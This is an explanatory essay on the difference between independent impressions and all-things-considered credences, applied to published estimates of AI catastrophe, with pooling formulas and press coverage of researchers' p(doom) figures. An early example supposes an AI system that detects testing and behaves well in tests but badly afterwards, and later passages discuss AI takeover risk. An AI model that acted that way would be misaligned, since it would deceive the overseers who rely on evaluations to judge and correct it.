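# Independent impressions and all-things-considered credences about AI catastrophe

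## What is the difference between an independent impression and an all-things-considered credence?

An independent impression is the opinion a person would hold on a question if they did not treat other people's opinions as evidence. An all-things-considered credence is the opinion they reach after counting those opinions as evidence and considering how reliable the people who hold them seem. The terms come from two overlapping communities, the rationalists, who gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong to discuss how to reason well, and the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with the time and money they have. Many people in both communities worry that artificial intelligence could end human civilisation, and a person's independent impression on that question can differ greatly from their all-things-considered credence.

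A credence is a degree of belief, which people state as a probability between 0 and 100 percent. It describes the believer's uncertainty, so it differs from a physical chance. For example, you can have a 100 percent credence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by AI, can happen at most once, so nobody can count how often it happens. People informally call their credence in it their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Two people can agree on everything that today's AI systems have done and still have p(doom)s of 2 percent and 40 percent.

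### Reasons and bare opinions

*Independent impressions*, a 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post by Michael Aird (as MichaelA), defines an independent impression as what you would believe "if you weren't updating your beliefs in light of peer disagreement". Aird wrote about beliefs, but the definition also applies to credences, which are beliefs with numbers attached. He uses "peer disagreement" to cover what other people believe and how far you trust their judgement on the topic. If you know why somebody holds a view, you can still weigh their argument like any other, and your impression may change. You leave out only "the mere fact that they believe what they believe".

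Suppose a woman reads several papers on AI risk and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent. A friend points out that a system able to notice when humans are testing it could behave well in the tests and badly afterwards. This argument is new to her and she finds it convincing, so she raises her estimate to 8 percent. Her impression is still independent, even though the idea came from the friend. A week later she learns that three researchers she respects all say 30 percent, but she hears none of their arguments. Her impression stays at 8 percent, but her all-things-considered credence rises, perhaps to 15 percent. How far it should rise is a harder problem.

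When she used the researchers' figure, she was deferring, which means moving a credence towards another person's because that person holds it, whatever their reasons. Most deference is ordinary. Michael Plant, commenting under Aird's post, gave the example of a patient who takes what a doctor prescribes for a minor ailment without checking the reasoning. People usually have reasons for their opinions, so someone who cannot see those reasons can still treat an opinion as evidence that they exist. That evidence is weaker if the researchers took their 30 percent from one another. Counting them as three separate sources would then be double counting, which means treating one piece of evidence, or one person's opinion, as if it were several independent ones.

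Aird illustrated the distinction with one of his own views. He found it plausible that an unrecoverable dystopia, a terrible state of the world from which humanity never escapes, is more likely than extinction, and he thought such risks deserved more priority than they got. Few of the people who had thought hard about existential risks seemed to agree, so he moved "somewhat" towards what most of them appeared to think. He cites no argument of theirs that changed his mind. Because he shifted only in response to how rare his opinion was, the shift changed his all-things-considered belief but not his independent impression.

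### How the distinction got its name

The idea of naming the two beliefs grew out of an argument about conformity. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, each subject judged the lengths of lines after a group of the experimenter's accomplices had unanimously given a wrong answer. Each subject faced the false consensus twelve times. A quarter of them never went along with it, 5 percent always did, and 32 percent of all the answers were wrong. Hal Finney revisited these results in *Conformity Questions* (2008), a post on Overcoming Bias, then a group blog. He was dismayed that the subjects had conformed so little, although textbooks usually present the experiment as a lesson in how readily people conform. He argued that when eight people deny the evidence of your senses, they are nearly always right and you should go with them.

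A reader, Rolf Nelson, replied that the discussion lacked a term for each person's opinion "before they factored in the opinions of the others". The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Independent impression* gives his comment as the apparent origin of the concept. *Naming beliefs* (Finney, 2008) then took up the point and asked readers for a name. Finney, a defender of conformity, thought this earlier opinion was arguably the more helpful one to know, both for majoritarians (people who think you should adopt the majority view) and for everyone else. Majoritarians have the most to lose without it, because they need a majority to follow, and a head count carries very little information if everyone reports an opinion they formed by looking at everyone else's.

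Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong and became a leading advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, suggested the term "independent impression", and Anna Salamon and others seconded him. Robin Hanson, the economist behind the blog, suggested "independent belief" and "first impression". Yudkowsky also suggested "initial thought" and "uncorrected impression". According to the wiki entry, the thread reached no clear consensus.

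A year later, Salamon and Rayhawk (2009) took up the proposal in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, which asks whether a habit as simple as hand-washing could help accurate ideas spread and contain bad ones, even when the people who hold them can't tell which is which. They considered a rule that people pass on only what they have checked themselves, but judged it far too restrictive, since anyone can check only a tiny share of what they believe. They preferred Nelson's idea, under which people would share both kinds of belief but label those that rest only on "evidence we've ourselves verified" as "individual impressions", and use "beliefs" for those that also draw on other people's impressions. Their concern was circular evidence, where an opinion passes through a group and returns to the person who started it as apparent confirmation.

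Salamon and Rayhawk's test is much stricter than Aird's. Aird would let the woman in the example use her friend's argument as soon as she understands it and finds it good, but Salamon and Rayhawk would also require her to verify the evidence it depends on. For a claim about how AI systems behave under test, that might mean running the experiments.

The distinction received little attention until 2017, when Katja Grace revived it in her posts. In one of them, *Impression track records*, Grace (2017) argued for scoring impressions separately from all-things-considered credences, because forming a good first opinion and merging everyone's opinions well may be quite different skills. She added that the record of impressions is more useful, because you need it to decide how much weight each source deserves. One commenter instinctively heard "impression" as a gut reaction, but took Grace to mean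 a considered judgement that leaves out other people's opinions, which is the sense that has lasted.

In a reply to a reader, Grace explained that a belief is what you would actually bet on, and an impression is your own sense of what seems true before you take account of other people's views. In her example, a friend's project strikes you as stupid, but several friends who do similar work are excited about it. Your impression is that it will fail, and your belief is that it will probably succeed. Grace let another person's view count toward your impression if it changes how things seem to you, but Aird made no such exception. This difference matters for a frightening subject. If hearing three researchers say 30 percent makes catastrophe feel more likely to you, your impression has risen under Grace's definition but not under Aird's.

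In the same year Gregory Lewis, apparently unaware of the older terms, wrote of "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". He used them to defend epistemic modesty, the view that your own impression deserves little or no more weight than that of an epistemic peer, someone you judge as likely as yourself to be right on the question. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) argues for a strong version, in which, other things being equal, the fact that a claim seems true to you should count for no more than the fact that it seems true to somebody else. Your final judgement should be the one that an idealised consensus of experts would imply. On dystopia, Aird moved only part of the way towards other people's views. Both men distinguish the two credences but disagree, potentially by a lot, about how far apart they will end up.

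Aird did not claim that his 2021 post was original. He wanted a short text to link to when telling people which kind of belief he was giving them. He also advised readers to keep track of both beliefs, say which one they are reporting, and act on the all-things-considered one.

### Inside view, outside view and a third number

This distinction differs from the one between inside and outside views, which the same people also use. Someone taking an inside view reasons from the particulars of a case, usually with some model of what causes what, while someone taking an outside view starts from a base rate, the frequency of some outcome among similar cases. When a commenter proposed renaming Aird's two beliefs "inside beliefs" and "outside beliefs", he objected that the names would cause confusion, because an independent impression can rest on an outside view and the people who disagree with you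 may be relying on inside views.

Both of his cases are easy to find in arguments about AI. Someone may hold a low p(doom) because earlier predictions of the end of the world have all failed. That is a pure outside view, but it is also an independent impression because it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion about AI. Someone else may raise their p(doom) because a friend's detailed theory of how AI training goes wrong impresses them, without having followed its reasoning. They are deferring to their friend's inside view.

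Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, described a similar confusion in the discussion of Lewis's essay. He mostly heard people at MIRI contrast a person's inside-view model with their belief, which combined corrections for doubts about the model, base rates, and deference to peers. He suggested distinguishing three things instead. Your inside-view model is what your theory of the case implies if you take it at face value. Your all-things-considered private signal adds outside-view reasoning and allows for the possibility that the model is wrong. Your all-things-considered belief also takes into account the views of your epistemic peers.

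In a hypothetical example, a researcher's theory of how AI systems acquire goals implies an 80 percent probability of catastrophe. She knows that theories of this kind often fail and that most feared disasters do not arrive, so she lowers the figure to 40 percent. Colleagues as able as she is mostly say 10 percent, so she settles on 20 percent, her all-things-considered credence. Her independent impression in Aird's sense is 40 percent, the private signal. The drop from 80 to 40 was not deference, because nobody else's opinion of AI risk played any part in it. Nor was 80 percent her own view, because she did not fully trust the theory. Bensinger's version is clumsier than a two-way distinction, but it is probably the better tool for p(doom), because so many estimates start from a theory that its own holder only half trusts.

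### Hanson's encyclopedia

All these definitions assume that people can tell their own evidence from what others have told them. Hanson (2009), in *Comment on 'The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice'*, thought separating direct from indirect evidence was the post's most promising concrete suggestion, but asked where to draw the line, since evidence can be indirect to many degrees. If he has recently looked something up in an encyclopedia, and another person vaguely remembers looking it up long ago, does he now hold an impression or a belief? Another commenter mentioned that some languages mark the source of a speaker's information in their grammar. In Eastern Pomo, a verb takes one of four suffixes depending on whether the speaker knows the thing directly, perceived it by a sense other than sight, inferred it, or heard it from someone.

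The encyclopedia fact is not an impression under Salamon and Rayhawk's wording, because Hanson has not verified it. It also doesn't count as an independent impression on a strict reading of the wiki entry, which rules out any deference to the beliefs of others, since trusting an encyclopedia means trusting its editors. By that standard, hardly anyone has an independent impression of AI catastrophe, because almost everything people know about the subject, from test scores to reports of how models misbehave, comes from someone else's account.

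The term is usable on a looser reading, in which an independent impression excludes other people's opinions on the question itself, here whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but can rely on background facts taken on trust. Most people who use the phrase probably mean this, and it works until the borrowed input is itself a contested forecast. Someone might take from a forecasting website the year in which AI will match human researchers, then reason carefully from there to a p(doom) of 25 percent. The reasoning is their own, but a different year might have led them to 10 percent. No wording of the definition settles whether the 25 percent is independent. The person can only say which parts they took on trust, much as the Pomo suffixes mark how a speaker knows something.

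### Two claims for keeping both numbers

Aird's stated reason for keeping both numbers was to avoid information cascades, in which people follow those before them and what each privately knows no longer reaches anyone else. In the 2008 discussion of conformity, one participant imagined a group in a burning building and suggested that someone who sees the fire might report noticing it "pre-consensually", before being influenced by the others' calm. The claim is that if members of a community state their independent impressions, their private evidence keeps circulating, and the community does not talk itself into a uniform and overconfident p(doom).

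The other claim is about fear, which Aird's post does not discuss. Some of people's fear about AI rests on other people's stated estimates, not on reasons they have examined themselves. Someone who writes down both numbers can see how much of their p(doom) came from other people, which is supposed to lessen their fear.

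## How is one number turned into the other?

You turn an independent impression into an all-things-considered credence by combining your own estimate with other people's. Suppose your impression is that AI catastrophe has a 5 percent chance. Three people you regard as epistemic peers put it at 10, 25 and 50 percent, and you don't hear their reasons. Depending on which of four rules from philosophy and forecasting you used, your all-things-considered credence would be about 0.2, 17, 22.5 or 59 percent.

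In principle, you can turn an independent impression into an all-things-considered credence with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives. You treat each peer's statement as evidence and ask how much likelier that peer would be to say "25 percent" if a catastrophe were coming than if none were. You then multiply your odds by this ratio. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 5 percent is 1/19.) In practice, hardly anyone has such ratios. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, calculated that someone with opinions on just two propositions, and two peers who round their credences to the nearest tenth, would have to divide their credence among more than 300,000 possibilities. They accept Bayes' theorem as the standard and look for simple rules that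 approximate it.

### Averaging the probabilities

The most familiar rule is a weighted average:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is your own impression, the other p's are your peers' credences, and the weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, the example gives (5 + 10 + 25 + 50) / 4 = 22.5 percent. If you trust yourself as much as your three peers combined, you give yourself half the weight and get 16.7 percent.

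Averaging makes sense if you think one of the experts is right but can't tell which. The LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears a probability of 1 percent from one expert and 10 percent from another. If that person thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, their own probability should be the average, 5.5 percent.

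Averaging has odd consequences, though. Easwaran and colleagues describe three peers with credences of 30, 50 and 80 percent. If the first averages with the second and then with the third, she ends at 60 percent, but in the opposite order she ends at 52.5 percent. An average also can't exceed the highest credence that goes into it. In an example they take from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97 percent sure of a dosage and an equally qualified colleague, working separately, is 96 percent sure. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident on hearing that her colleague agrees with her.

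Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that averaging may be justified as a procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth. But Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden note in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* that, in practice, averaging often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit the noise in past data.

### The geometric mean of odds

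Many forecasters prefer to combine odds. They multiply everyone's odds together and take the root that matches the number of people:

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

To turn the result back into a probability, you divide the odds by one plus the odds. In the example the odds are 1/19, 1/9, 1/3 and 1. Their product is 1/513, and its fourth root is about 0.21, which gives a probability of 17.4 percent.

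This is lower than the plain average because the method compares odds by ratio. Going from 1 to 10 percent multiplies the odds by 11, while going from 10 to 50 percent multiplies them by only 9. In the plain average, the peer's estimate of 50 percent makes up more than half of the total, and a low estimate can do little to offset it. For the two experts at 1 and 10 percent, the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2 percent.

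Jaime Sevilla recommends this rule as the default in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, although he would use the plain average for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. In the two large empirical comparisons he knew of, the geometric mean of odds did better than the average or the median. Such comparisons need questions whose answers are known, so they are only indirect evidence about AI catastrophe. Sevilla also argues that only this rule makes the group as a whole behave like a Bayesian. When everyone interprets new evidence the same way, the group reaches the same figure whether its members update before or after pooling their credences.

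If everyone says 30 percent, the geometric mean is 30 percent, no matter how many people agree. That is reasonable when they all have the same information. Dietrich and List think the choice between this rule and multiplication depends on whether people's opinions rest on shared or private information.

### Multiplying the odds

If each person has separate evidence, their evidence should add up, and with odds that means multiplying without taking a root:

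o = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ

Easwaran and colleagues defend this rule, which they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". Multiplying the two doctors' odds, about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, gives about 768 to 1, a probability above 99.8 percent. Each doctor was less than certain because they might have made a mistake, but they are very unlikely to have separately made mistakes that led to the same dosage. Easwaran and colleagues call it synergy when agreement moves a credence beyond what any one person held. In *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), Richard Pettigrew and Jonathan Weisberg explain that for opinions about objective chances, multiplication in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own.

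The AI example comes out at 1/513, or about 0.2 percent. All three peers were more worried than you were, yet hearing from them cut your credence to a twenty-fifth of what it was. This happens because the rule treats 50 percent as the credence of somebody with no evidence either way. The peer who said 50 percent therefore has no effect, and the peers at 10 and 25 percent count as evidence against a catastrophe.

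Plain multiplication can go badly wrong because its result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose you have no idea when Bob was born, so you give April 8 a chance of 1 in 365. Alice tells you that it is either April 8 or April 9, and that she thinks the two equally likely. If you apply the rule to the question "is it April 8?", her 50 percent leaves your 1 in 365 unchanged, although she has narrowed 365 days down to two. If you apply it to all 365 dates at once, you get the right answer, 50 percent. "Catastrophe or no catastrophe" is likewise only one way to divide up the future of AI.

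### Multiplying from a shared prior

Easwaran and colleagues repair the rule by letting the neutral point move. Suppose some friends in Southern California are planning a day at the beach. They all know that it is sunny there about 80 percent of the time, so a friend who says 80 percent has reported no news. What counts as evidence is how far each person has moved from the starting point they share, known as a prior. If the prior odds are o₀, the formula is:

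o = o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × (o₂/o₀) × … × (oₙ/o₀)

Suppose you and your three peers all began at 10 percent, which is odds of 1/9. You then found some reassuring evidence that roughly halved your odds (a factor of 9/19). The peer now at 10 percent found nothing that changed their odds, the peer at 25 percent tripled theirs, and the peer at 50 percent multiplied theirs by nine. Together these shifts multiply the prior odds by about 12.8, which gives odds of 1.42, or 59 percent, higher than any of your peers' credences.

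Everything now depends on the prior. With the same four credences, the result changes as follows:

| Shared prior | All-things-considered credence |
| --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 93 percent |
| 10 percent | 59 percent |
| 20 percent | 11 percent |
| 25 percent | 5 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.2 percent |

The last row comes from multiplication. A prior of 10 percent is no better justified than one of 5 or 20, and much of the argument about AI catastrophe is over which prior is reasonable. It also isn't clear that people who disagree about AI ever had a common prior from which to measure their shifts.

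The other assumption is that the shifts come from separate evidence. Easwaran and colleagues suggest raising the odds of people whose opinions overlap to a power below one, so that five peers who provide as much evidence as three independent ones would each get an exponent of 3/5. If your three peers all moved because of the same paper, each would get an exponent of 1/3, and the result would fall from 59 percent to about 14 percent. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula can set these exponents properly.

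Separate judgement can matter even when people share all of their evidence. Suppose two meteorologists look at the same data, and each is 75 percent sure that it supports a 60 percent chance of rain and 25 percent sure that it supports a 40 percent chance. Each therefore gives rain a 55 percent chance. When they find that they agree, they should become 90 percent sure of the higher reading, which raises the chance of rain to 58 percent. More colleagues who agree would push it towards 60 percent but never past it, because that is the highest chance they think the data might support. Most people with an opinion on AI catastrophe read the same papers, so this is probably a closer model for them than the two doctors.

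### Lewis's case for modesty

These rules leave open whether you should treat a peer's opinion as equal to your own. In an essay on epistemic modesty, Lewis argues that you should. He imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at judging trees and disagree about whether one is an oak. After each has heard everything the other has to say, Adam is 80 percent sure that it is and Beatrice 40 percent. Oliver hears both figures and knows that the two are peers, but knows nothing about the tree. He has no reason to favour either, so he says 60 percent. Over ten thousand such disagreements, he would make smaller errors by splitting the difference each time than by leaning towards one of them.

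Adam can see all of this as well as Oliver can. If he stays at 80 percent, he must think his opinion is more likely to be right than Beatrice's, and he has already accepted that it isn't. He might reply that he has reasons Oliver lacks, but Lewis answers that the 80 percent already reflects them. If Adam moves to 60 and then adjusts upwards because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he counts his own view twice.

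Lewis adds that averaging helps more as the number of people grows, just as taking more readings helps with a poor thermometer. The average of ten guesses has about a third of the expected error of one guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. These figures hold only if the errors are independent and scatter around the truth. If everyone's errors lean the same way, the average does too, and a reader of the essay objected that Lewis had assumed there was no such shared bias. Lewis gives more than equal weight to people who know more than you do. He compares an amateur's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, since the sundial adds nothing once you have read the clock.

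Even if you accept the symmetry between Adam and Beatrice, it doesn't follow that Oliver should say 60. The geometric mean of odds gives 62 and plain multiplication gives 73, and both treat Adam and Beatrice exactly alike. Easwaran and colleagues think equal weight requires only that the result not depend on who holds which credence. They think the usual examples have misled philosophers into equating equal weight with averaging. In those examples, you are 80 percent sure of a claim and your peer is 80 percent sure that it is false, so averaging and plain multiplication both give 50. Lewis concedes in a footnote that averaging isn't quite right, but expects a more exact rule to give much the same answer. That is plausible for two people who have talked everything through. Lewis also applies it to people who know only each other's numbers, and the case of the two doctors counts against that.

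### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky published the best-known attack on modesty, the short book *Inadequate Equilibria*, in 2017. He argues that whether you can expect to do better than the experts depends on the incentives they face. If a share price is wrong, anyone who notices can make money by trading on it, and their trades correct the price, so an amateur should trust the market price. By contrast, Yudkowsky thought the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was far too tight, but nobody outside the bank could get rich by correcting the mistake, and the people in charge suffered little for making it. He wants people to judge each case on its merits and to learn from their track record when to trust themselves. He rejects the argument for modesty that cranks feel just as sure as you do, because a rule strict enough to restrain every crank would also stop people who have good grounds for disagreeing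 with the experts.

In the discussion of his essay, Lewis reduced the dispute to two claims: that experts do worse than a careful outsider would on many questions, and that outsiders can reliably tell which questions those are. He doubted the second in particular. He found the successes in Yudkowsky's book unconvincing, since the argument about the Bank of Japan came from a recognised authority and another was a medical treatment tried on a single person. He thought the rationalists had one big success, on AI, and little else. Defenders of Yudkowsky said that his circle had a very good record, and used it as evidence against modesty. If someone took AI seriously before most experts did, that is a reason to listen to them about AI, but it is little evidence on whether their p(doom) should be 10 or 90 percent.

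### The philosophers' dispute

Philosophers had been arguing about the same problem for years under the name of peer disagreement. Their definition of a peer is stricter than the one used in arguments about AI, since it usually requires the same evidence as well as equal ability. Adam Elga and Christensen take the conciliatory position that you should move towards your peer's view. In Christensen's best-known example, five people share a restaurant bill and add a 20 percent tip. You work out in your head that each owes $43, and a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. It would be strange to remain sure that the answer is $43.

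Thomas Kelly is the leading defender of the steadfast view, which holds that it can be reasonable to keep your opinion when a peer disagrees. On this account, what you should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If you have read the evidence correctly and your peer has misread it, moving halfway towards them takes you away from the correct reading. The weakness of this position is that misreading the evidence feels the same as reading it correctly. Even critics of equal weight admit that conciliation is attractive for matters of perception, as when you and a friend see different horses win a race. The evidence on AI catastrophe suits Kelly's view better, because it includes long arguments that people can follow well or badly. But people also most often overrate how well they have followed arguments of this kind.

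Most philosophers also don't accept modesty, so a modest person who defers to them should give it up. Lewis's answer is to be modest about everything except modesty, which he admits is inelegant, and Elga proposed a similar exemption. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, doubts that such an exemption can work, since anyone who claims it must explain how they found the truth about rationality when so many able philosophers missed it. He thinks a person can rationally go on believing modestly while doubting that modesty is the right theory.

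### Who counts as a peer?

All of this presupposes a list of people whose opinions count. In the AI example, small changes to the list do as much as a change of rule:

| Whose credences you add to your own 5 percent | Average | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplication from a 10 percent prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 25 and 50 | 22.5 | 17.4 | 59 |
| 10 and 25 | 13.3 | 11.1 | 14 |
| 1, 10, 25 and 50 | 18.2 | 10.3 | 11 |
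| 50 only | 27.5 | 18.7 | 32 |

If you drop the most worried peer or add one very unworried person, the result of multiplication from a shared prior falls from 59 percent to between 11 and 14 percent. The two averages move less, but the geometric mean still falls by more than a third in both cases.

Lewis recognised the problem and illustrated it with the existence of God. Most people believe in God, most philosophers don't, and most philosophers of religion do. Philosophers of religion know the arguments best, but people who already believe are more likely to take up the subject, so Lewis discounted their majority and arrived at a credence of about 10 percent that God exists. The same problem arises with AI. The people who have thought longest about catastrophe include leaders of AI safety organisations, some of whom answered a survey in 2026, but few people choose that work unless they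 already think the danger is serious. Engineers at AI companies know the systems well, but their money and careers depend on them. Professional forecasters have track records, but on other questions.

You could also choose your peers by what they say about AI, and leave out the person at 50 percent because 50 percent seems absurd. That uses your own impression twice, once as one of the opinions and again to decide whose opinions count. Conciliatory philosophers usually answer that you must judge people's reliability on grounds independent of the disputed question. Elga saw that this is hard in wide-ranging disagreements. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too, so neither has a neutral record for judging whether the other is a peer. Similarly, someone at 5 percent and someone at 50 percent are likely to disagree about how AI training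 works, how fast AI will improve and how well governments will respond.

When the experts are divided, Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer. One way to follow this advice is to use imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's opinion as a set of probabilities instead of a single figure. Lee Elkin and Richard Pettigrew survey this approach, among others, in *Opinion Pooling*. In the example, the set could run from 5 to 50 percent, which would accurately reflect what the four people think but give you little help in deciding what to do.

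## Which number are people giving when they state a chance of AI catastrophe?

Most people who state a chance of AI catastrophe don't say whether it is their independent impression or their all-things-considered credence. One exception is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. In a 2024 video, he put the existential risk from AI at more than 50 percent. He said he doesn't give that figure "because there are other people who think it's less", and that his estimate would be 10 to 20 percent if it "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

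Hinton didn't explain how he got from one figure to the other, but the two figures limit how much weight he could have given his own impression. Suppose that impression was exactly 50 percent and he averaged it with other people's credences. Even if everyone he knows had said zero, he could have given himself no more than 40 percent of the weight and still ended at 20 percent. If they averaged a more plausible 5 percent, he would reach 15 percent by giving himself 22 percent of the weight. With the geometric mean of odds, the same figures give a weight of 41 percent. In all these cases he gave other people's opinions more weight than his own, on a subject few people know better than he does.

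### What happened to Hinton's two numbers

In an earlier interview, transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent" and would add only that it was "not inconceivable". When BBC Radio 4 asked him about an AI apocalypse in December 2024, he replied "10% to 20%", as ZME Science reported. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) applied that range to the next thirty years. The range is probably the same figure that took everybody's opinions into account, since the numbers match, but both outlets presented it as Hinton's estimate.

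It is hard to know what "shortens odds" means unless the number is labeled as an independent impression or an all-things-considered credence. An all-things-considered credence can rise because someone's own view has changed, or because the people around them have become more worried. Hinton's own impression could have stayed above 50 percent while his all-things-considered credence rose.

The missing label can also lead readers to count the same opinions twice. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, opened an article with Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, then asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. A reader might reasonably lower Hinton's figure, but Hinton had already lowered it to allow for people who think the risk is small. One of them was presumably Yann LeCun, who plays down the threat and shared the Turing Award, computing's highest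 prize, with Hinton.

Hinton's higher figure appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. The page, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, quotes him as saying that the risk is "more than 50 percent" and correctly introduces this as one of his personal estimates, but it leaves out his 10 to 20 percent figure. The higher figure is the right one to use for pooling experts' opinions, because it doesn't already include other people's views. But someone who reads only that page won't learn that Hinton thinks a lower number is plausible after taking those views into account.

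The page also lists estimates from other well-known researchers, and most of them are harder to classify:

- Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, said in 2023 that he had got to around 20 percent. He had been asking people for arguments that would stop him worrying, and nobody had supplied one. His figure therefore sounds like an independent impression.
- Jan Leike, who now helps lead alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, heard an interviewer guess "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent" and said he would probably give the same range.
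- Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said 70 percent in 2023 and called people below about 20 percent very unreasonable. Someone who thinks that of the people who disagree with him is unlikely to move far towards them, so his two numbers were probably close together.
- Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, said over 80 percent in 2023, up from about 20 percent two years before. Four times the estimate is a big change, and the quotation doesn't show whether arguments, events or other people's opinions caused it.

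A note at the foot of the page objects to single p(doom) figures because people can give high numbers for different reasons. One person may think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, while another thinks it can but won't.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the post had over 150 million views.

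Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believe, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. CBS News kept the "more than" in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Maxwell (2026), writing for the San Francisco news site SFist, used the headline *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, which turned a lower limit into an estimate and dropped the "personally". The summary above her article added a condition that was not in Hubinger's sentence, "without proper safeguards".

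"Personally" might suggest an independent impression, but Hubinger probably used it to show that he was now speaking only for himself, having just written "we" on behalf of his colleagues. An all-things-considered credence is personal in that sense too. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* interpreted the word this way and reported that Anthropic had not officially assigned a 10 percent chance to human extinction. The same word describes Hinton's 50 percent on the book's website, but there it does mean a view that leaves out other people's opinions.

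The words "more than" don't settle the question either, because someone with an impression of 60 percent and an all-things-considered credence of 12 percent could truthfully say "more than 10 percent" of both. If Hubinger did defer to other people, deferring to his colleagues at Anthropic would probably have raised his figure, while deferring to AI researchers in general would probably have lowered it. His post doesn't show which kind of number he gave.

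Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon's claim that executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If that is true, some published figures are numbers the speaker thought would be well received, rather than credences of either kind. The claim is one person's report of private conversations, which outsiders can't check. It is also hard for them to distinguish a wish to sound sensible from deference to sceptics, because a figure lowered out of deference will usually sound more sensible too.

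Two days after Coxon's post, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Hinton had told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". We learn even less from this than from his radio answer in 2024. People can find an estimate reasonable without sharing it, and someone whose own impression is above 50 percent could describe 10 percent this way out of respect for people who are less worried. If Hinton was again allowing for the opinions of everybody he knows, his remark is also weak support for Hubinger's figure, because some of those people hold views much like Hubinger's.

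### Panic over unlabelled numbers

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic after millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction, though it did not measure how frightened they were. The article explained that a 10 percent p(doom) inside a lab can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty", while almost nobody would accept a risk of that size from an aircraft. People who interpreted the number like an aircraft's failure rate were treating a credence as a measured frequency, which is a bigger mistake than confusing an independent impression with an all-things-considered credence.

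Axios listed Hubinger's figure alongside 10 to 20 percent from Hinton, up to 20 percent from Elon Musk, and a 25 percent chance from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that things go "really, really badly". These figures measure different things, which readers could easily miss. Amodei's phrase covers outcomes short of extinction, and Hubinger was talking about ten years, while the Guardian had reported Hinton's range for thirty. If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's 10 to 20 percent would mean about 3.5 to 7 percent over ten years, and Hubinger's 10 percent would grow to 27 percent over thirty. The risk surely isn't constant, but the comparison shows that Hubinger's number is much more pessimistic than it looks beside Hinton's.

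The choice of event can affect a person's figure as much as deference to other people's opinions. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training AI on human feedback, gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future in that time. In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. He mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time, which would put his chance of extinction at about 9 percent.

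### Forecasters who show their working

A few people show where their numbers come from. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument for AI catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, such as 65 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives by 2070 and 80 percent that people have strong incentives to build it. He multiplied the six and got about 5 percent. Twelve people reviewed his argument, and most gave their own probabilities for the separate steps. The reviewers' overall figures ranged from 0.00002 percent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 percent (Soares).

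These are probably the best published examples of independent impressions of AI catastrophe, since each reviewer gave reasons for each number. But other people's opinions still had some influence. Kokotajlo, who arrived at 65 percent, included an "argument from minimal deference to pessimists", presumably meaning that anyone who gives pessimists even a little weight can't end up with a tiny probability. For example, averaging a credence of 0.1 percent with Soares's 77 percent gives nearly 8 percent, even if Soares gets only a tenth of the weight.

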